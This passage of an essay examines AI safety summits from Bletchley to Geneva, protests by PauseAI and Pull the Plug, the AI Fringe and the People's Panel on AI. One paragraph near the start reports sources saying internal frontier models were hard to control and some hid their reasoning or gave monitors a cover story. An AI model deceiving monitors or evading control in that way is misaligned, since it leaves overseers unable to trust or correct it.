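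They had also changed their minds quickly. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at roughly 65% of the pace in their earlier scenario. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had barely moved. A forecast that can shift this much in three months could shift back. Still, these forecasters now disagree over months or a few years, neither of which is remote.

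Mills drew on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and that the models had been hard or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some models had hidden their reasoning or given monitors a cover story. Some of the anonymous sources think the problem can be fixed. Others want companies to stop training new models entirely, which is close to what the protesters at Bletchley demanded. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company, and OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

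On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment (passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym, 2026). No incident had prompted the delay. Axios's report, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), presents the essay as a sequel to one from September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which argued that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models.

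PauseAI could claim only partial vindication here. The same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build it first, the benefits are great and Amodei believes that safe AI is possible. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, probably a slight underestimate. Lifland wanted a real pause, followed by negotiations with China, and a slow resumption only if those failed.

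PauseAI was therefore more accurate about dates than the letter. It is much less clear whether a pause in 2023 would have helped. It might have given safety researchers more time, or less cautious developers might have used it to catch up. Even if powerful AI is near, catastrophe may not be, because that also depends on whether people can control the AI.

The forecasts also don't settle whether present harms deserved equal time at Bletchley, because that depends on certainty and fairness as well as timing. A severe risk that may be four years away is a strong reason to hold a summit on it, but someone a faulty system has wrongly accused of benefit fraud needs help now. Ministers could have acted on that harm with more confidence, because they knew it was happening and which public bodies were responsible.

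Polling partly supports each side. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its potential concerns about AI, after job losses and the effect on human relationships (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The finding is more believable because it is inconvenient for the foundation's own cause. It is also compatible with Control AI's poll, since people can support a ban on superhuman AI and still worry more about their jobs.

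### The London march of 2026

On 28 February 2026 the two camps marched together from OpenAI's London office through King's Cross to the offices of Google and Meta. PauseAI UK organised the march with Pull the Plug, a new group concerned with the harms of existing AI, and other grassroots organisations. In its press release, PauseAI (2026) called on the heads of the leading AI companies to publicly support a pause, a milder demand than the one at Bletchley.

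Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, had set up Pull the Plug with Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor. Lurken saw good points on both sides and did not think people had to choose between them. Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's global chief executive, told the crowd that they had come with different concerns, "safety, ethics, labor, democracy, art, human dignity", and had all concluded that AI should slow down. Speakers and marchers talked about extinction, autonomous weapons, corporate power and data centres' use of water. Three picture-book authors and illustrators had come because they feared AI was copying their work and replacing them. No published account names a trade union among the organisers, so the march included workers' worries more than it involved the unions that had coordinated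 the 2023 letter.

PauseAI said more than 300 people took part. Transformer put the peak at about 300 and gave Pull the Plug's figure of 500 for the whole day, including the discussion afterwards. The peak and whole-day figures are compatible because people came and went. A volunteer's account in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) mentions "thousands", which is hard to reconcile with the other estimates. Even 300 would be at least six times the crowd at Bletchley.

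The alliance may be hard to keep together. In the blog post *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*, one marcher complained that the speakers used too much "doomer" rhetoric. Miller calls job automation and killer robots very important concerns in their own right, but also "a good stepping stone towards confronting the risk of extinction", and PauseAI UK still presents itself as a movement about future AI. Pull the Plug's priority, by contrast, is for citizens' assemblies, made up of ordinary people, to make legally binding decisions about how AI should be developed.

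## The AI Fringe, the People's Panel and participation at later summits

The People's Panel on AI had already tried a much milder version of Pull the Plug's idea in the week of the Bletchley summit. Its eleven members, randomly chosen from the public, followed the summit and the AI Fringe for four days, then made non-binding recommendations. The panel's organisers hoped that later summits would include something similar.

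### The AI Fringe and its partners

The Fringe ran from 30 October to 3 November 2023, with events around the UK and its main talks at the British Library in London. *AI Fringe* (Smith, 2023) lists a theme for each day. The first two days were about widening the conversation and defining AI safety in practice. Wednesday covered biology, people, culture and climate, Thursday covered work, safety, law and democracy, and Friday looked ahead. The organisers wanted to bring industry, civil society and academia together and to offer a platform to "all communities", including underrepresented ones. They put recordings of the talks online.

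The programme included people and subjects that had little or no place at Bletchley Park. Gina Neff, who led the strategy group of the research programme Responsible AI UK, spent the Monday there. Her *AI Safety Summit Diary* (Neff, 2023) describes a panel on how to stop AI from widening social gaps. The event was open to the public, but not everyone could get there. One of the panel's speakers, Linda Bonyo, founder of Lawyers Hub, had managed to get into the UK, but asked about the other 10,000 African lawyers who couldn't get a visa.

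Smith wrote that the organisers ran the Fringe "completely independently" of the summit. In their own report, the AI Fringe organisers called it, more modestly, "a separate event". Ten of its 24 listed partners also had places at Bletchley Park:

- Ada Lovelace Institute
- Alan Turing Institute
- British Academy
- Center for Democracy & Technology
- Faculty
- Google DeepMind
- Mozilla
- Partnership on AI
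- Responsible AI UK
- techUK

Three of these ten had also worked with the government on its preparatory events, as had the British Standards Institution, another Fringe partner. The other partners included Accenture, Barclays, the law firm Clifford Chance and the Institute for the Future of Work, but no trade unions.

The Fringe was therefore independent of the government but not of industry. Faculty, a British AI company, sponsored it and edited the industry chapter of its report. Faculty (2023) also invited guests to a cocktail bar on the Thursday evening to celebrate the summit, the Fringe and "an important milestone for the AI industry".

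The organiser, Milltown Partners, is a communications and policy consultancy that advertises help with "public policy and regulatory debates to protect and grow businesses" and counts technology companies among its clients. No client list from 2023 seems to be public, so it is unclear whether the firm was working for AI developers when it ran the Fringe. BestinBrussels' *Milltown Partners* (2025), a directory entry, lists clients of the firm's Brussels office, including Dropbox, Indeed and the accounting software company Intuit. The clients in BestinBrussels' *Milltown Partners* (2026) include Mozilla and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI. Lobbying.ie's *Milltown Partners Group Limited (Milltown Partners)*, from the Irish lobbying register, records that the firm arranged meetings between Intuit and officials about small businesses' use of AI.

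None of those companies is a leading developer of frontier models, but several have an obvious interest in AI policy. Milltown therefore had good reason to publish its client list when it organised a public debate on the subject. Those clients' interests are not evidence that the firm slanted the programme, and the Fringe's report suggests it did not. The civil society chapter calls for primary legislation, rejects voluntary codes like those agreed at Bletchley as ineffective, and criticises the new AI Safety Institute for concentrating on frontier models. It also calls for a bill on AI at work and consultation with workers' representatives. The industry chapter accepts the need for regulation too, but says the government should develop it "through close partnership with industry".

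### The AI and Society Forum

Rachel Coldicutt, a technology researcher, spent the summer of 2023 working with others in civil society to broaden the summit and make it more transparent. By October she had concluded that this would not happen. She pointed out that the press release announcing the summit had quoted five companies and nobody from a university or civil society. She thought AI safety was mainly a question of power, which technologists had turned into a technical puzzle. She wanted the whole of society involved because whoever set global rules for AI would have global power.

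Coldicutt's team at Promising Trouble held the AI and Society Forum in London on 31 October. *AI Safety is a Social Problem* (Coldicutt, 2023) announced it as an event for campaigners, activists and "experts by experience" who had no big institution behind them. There were 154 free tickets, and attendees were to shape most of the day, apart from a couple of keynotes. *Let's Make AI Work for 8 Billion People Not 8 Billionaires* (Coldicutt, 2023) reports that about 150 people came and 40 contributors took part in 18 sessions. The subjects included bias, automation in education, the use of AI at borders and in the justice system, and labour organising.

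This programme was much closer to the open letter's concerns than the summit's was, and the Forum had a better claim than the Fringe to speak for people outside institutions. But the Forum had almost no access to the summit. Ed Husic, Australia's minister for industry and science, came for a side conversation in the afternoon, but by then the summit was a day away and the government had settled its agenda and guest list. The Forum and the Fringe were not really rivals, since Promising Trouble later contributed to the civil society chapter of the Fringe's report.

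### Eleven people, four days

Connected by Data, which had also helped coordinate the open letter, organised the People's Panel in six weeks. The Mozilla Foundation and two Cambridge research programmes funded it. The Ada Lovelace Institute paid for an independent evaluation, and Milltown had a seat on the advisory group. Hopkins Van Mil, the firm that ran the discussions, said in its October announcement, *Bringing people together on a topic that affects us all* (2023), that the panel would have 12 members, but 11 took part.

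The Sortition Foundation, which specialises in selecting people by lottery, chose the panel's members to reflect the country's mix of ages, genders and ethnic groups. It also considered their familiarity with AI, their region, whether they lived in a town or the countryside, and how deprived their area was. Tennison and Davies, in *Let's give people power over AI*, mention retired engineers, carers, civil servants and tearoom owners. All the members lived in England, although some of their recommendations were for the whole UK.

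The members went to selected Fringe sessions, questioned experts, tried out generative AI tools and watched the livestream from Bletchley Park. They discussed what they had learned every day, and one of them, Janet Wiegold, recalled waking at three in the morning to write down questions. On the Friday they spent the morning on their recommendations and presented them that afternoon to people from industry, government, universities and civil society. Davies, in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*, gives all seven, in summary:

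1. a global governing body for AI that includes citizens, impartial experts and governments, with a role for the global south
2. a British system of governance with citizens "at the heart of decision making" and experts supplying evidence
3. efforts to raise awareness of AI in schools, homes, workplaces and communities
4. training for people whose work changes, perhaps paid for by employers' contributions
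5. a continued national conversation on AI, including keeping the panel itself going
6. collaboration on a vision of life in which AI serves human needs
7. transparency at all times, for example through a "black box" recorder for AI models, open to scrutiny when something goes wrong

The panel also compared what it had heard with what the public might worry about. Members were glad that speakers had discussed jobs, education, elections and the creative industries, and that governments at Bletchley had recognised the importance of safety. They wanted more about the climate, the power of technologists, the harm that AI already does through social media, and how citizens could take part in decisions. They also wanted more on practical safety systems for dealing with AI "as a possible weapon of mass destruction".

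That last request doesn't fit the quarrel between the two camps. After following both the summit and the Fringe, the members wanted more on both a severe risk and present harms, and apparently saw no need to choose between them.

### What a small panel can show

Eleven people are too few to measure public opinion, since one person changing their mind would move the result by nine percentage points. People who agree to spend most of a week discussing AI are also probably more interested in it than those who decline. The Fringe's report acknowledges that no one group can speak for the whole public and that the members did not agree on everything. A lottery is also a poor way to reach affected communities. Someone whom an algorithm had fired or wrongly flagged for benefit fraud had only a tiny chance of being selected, so the panel did not meet the open letter's demand that those most exposed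 to harm have a seat.

The organisers influenced the results to some extent. They asked the panel's members, among other things, to imagine how people might take part in future decisions about AI, and several of the recommendations were for more public involvement. The members may have meant this sincerely, but they did not raise the subject unprompted.

A panel can show what people think once they have had time to learn, which surveys mostly can't. Connected by Data argued that the results "prove" the public can understand AI quickly and at fairly low cost. One group with professional facilitators and a week of experts can't prove that, but its recommendations are at least evidence that it is possible. They are sensible and fairly specific, and the recommended "black box" would be useful to an accident investigator.

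Most of the panel's members arrived afraid of AI. According to Tennison and Davies, they became more hopeful after discovering its limits, for instance that ChatGPT could not answer questions about the day's weather. Chatbots can now look that up, and models have improved enormously in other ways, so hope based on those limits may not last. The members also became more confident that they could challenge a bad use of AI, and that confidence does not depend on the models staying weak.

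There is little sign that the panel changed policy. Antony Walker, techUK's deputy chief executive, told the members that their event was the most important of the week for him, and two members opened techUK's Digital Ethics Summit in December. Others took part in discussions about AI in education. In the foreword to their report, the Fringe's organisers wrote that they were encouraged that the government's response to its AI white paper consultation reflected some of the issues raised that week, such as bias, privacy and skills. But officials had cited the white paper as their answer to bias before the Fringe began, so the overlap doesn't show influence.

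The fifth recommendation was for a continued national conversation. The members kept meeting monthly on Zoom, but in its *People’s Panel on AI Bulletin 7* (February 2024), Connected by Data promised support only until the end of March and appealed for sponsors. In Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Citizens assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*, researchers were still asking the government for a permanent citizens' assembly on AI. The article cites a 2025 Ada Lovelace Institute survey in which 60% of British adults felt that they had no meaningful input into the government's decisions about AI.

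The Fringe was still active in 2026, when it joined techUK for drinks and a panel discussion about that year's summit in India. Milltown Partners' invitation, *AI Fringe x techUK*, described the event as a chance to "connect with fellow leaders".

### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

Connected by Data also asked the organisers of future summits to fund and run a similar panel alongside each one. The best account of what followed is *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026), by four researchers and advocates from the National Law University Delhi and the Global Network Initiative, a human rights coalition that includes technology companies. The paper found that governments had gradually opened the summits to civil society but had given it little influence over agendas or decisions. It mentions no randomly selected panel at any of the summits.

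They say little about the second summit, held in Seoul in 2024, and describe no particular channel for civil society there. For the 2025 Paris summit, the French government set up a steering committee and working groups that included people from outside government. These had "variable impact", and access to the main summit remained restricted.

The Indian government went much further for its February 2026 summit. Beforehand, it formed working groups and expert groups, and it accredited events run by other organisations. It included civil society sessions in the main programme and let the general public attend. Hickok and colleagues held an accredited event for more than 400 people. But civil society could not attend on the day Narendra Modi, the prime minister, spoke to heads of state and senior executives. Hickok and colleagues wrote that the lasting image of the summit was of Modi holding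 hands with technology chiefs, who were all men and mostly American.

The British government invited few people from civil society to Bletchley Park, but guests such as Amba Kak and Marietje Schaake spoke directly to ministers and executives. Far more people could attend the summit in New Delhi, though most of them probably had less chance of speaking to anybody with power.

Hickok and colleagues describe a "participation paradox" in which hosts increasingly invite civil society groups to speak on panels but still exclude them from setting the agenda and making decisions. They are not neutral, since they took part and want a larger role for organisations like their own. But they credit the Indian government for what it did, and their complaint about the leaders' day is about a specific event, so others could check it.

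It is less clear whether wider participation changed the outcomes. In New Delhi, governments gave more weight to access to AI, national sovereignty and the needs of developing countries. Civil society had pressed for some of this, but an Indian government might have chosen it anyway. More than 90 countries signed the New Delhi declaration, compared with 28 and the European Union at Bletchley, so the summits clearly include more governments now. The declaration endorses cooperation with groups outside government, but it does not address human rights or create a way to track whether signatories keep their voluntary promises.

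Hickok and colleagues discuss civil society and academia in general but don't mention trade unions, so their analysis cannot show whether workers fared any better after Bletchley.

Part of the trouble is that each host starts from scratch. The summits have no permanent secretariat, no transparent way of choosing the next host and no standard procedure for turning outside contributions into decisions. Groups often learn late how they can take part, which is especially hard on those with little money or a long way to travel. A secretariat would be fairly cheap and would help even if the summits stayed small.

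A more contentious proposal comes from Hickok and colleagues, who want "mingled tracks", in which governments, companies and civil society deliberate together, instead of the two separate tracks that Velasco and colleagues recommended. In their experience, discussions in a separate track rarely reach the people making decisions. Separate talks make sense for technical negotiations like the one on testing at Bletchley, but much less for setting a summit's agenda, which hosts do months beforehand, when room capacity hardly matters.

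### Plans for Geneva

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Albert Rösti, the Swiss environment minister, announced the dates in July 2026 at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a United Nations meeting that drew several thousand people from more than 170 countries. The dialogue is a small step towards the global cooperation that the People's Panel wanted, though there is no sign that the panel inspired it. It is a forum rather than a governing body.

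La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports that Rösti called for genuinely multi-stakeholder processes on behalf of the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of about forty governments that Switzerland chaired that year. His call concerned AI governance in general and the UN's practices in particular, so it was not a promise of seats at the Geneva summit. But he also said participation by everyone, including developing countries, would be one of Switzerland's priorities for the summit.

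In August the Swiss government set the broad direction of the Geneva summit. It put Fabiola Gianotti, a former director-general of the particle physics laboratory CERN, in charge of delivering it and planned to spend nearly six million francs on organising it, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Hickok and colleagues had warned in March that participation from developing countries might fall in Geneva without a dedicated effort, and that paying for travel would not be enough. They also wanted civil society to help set the agenda.
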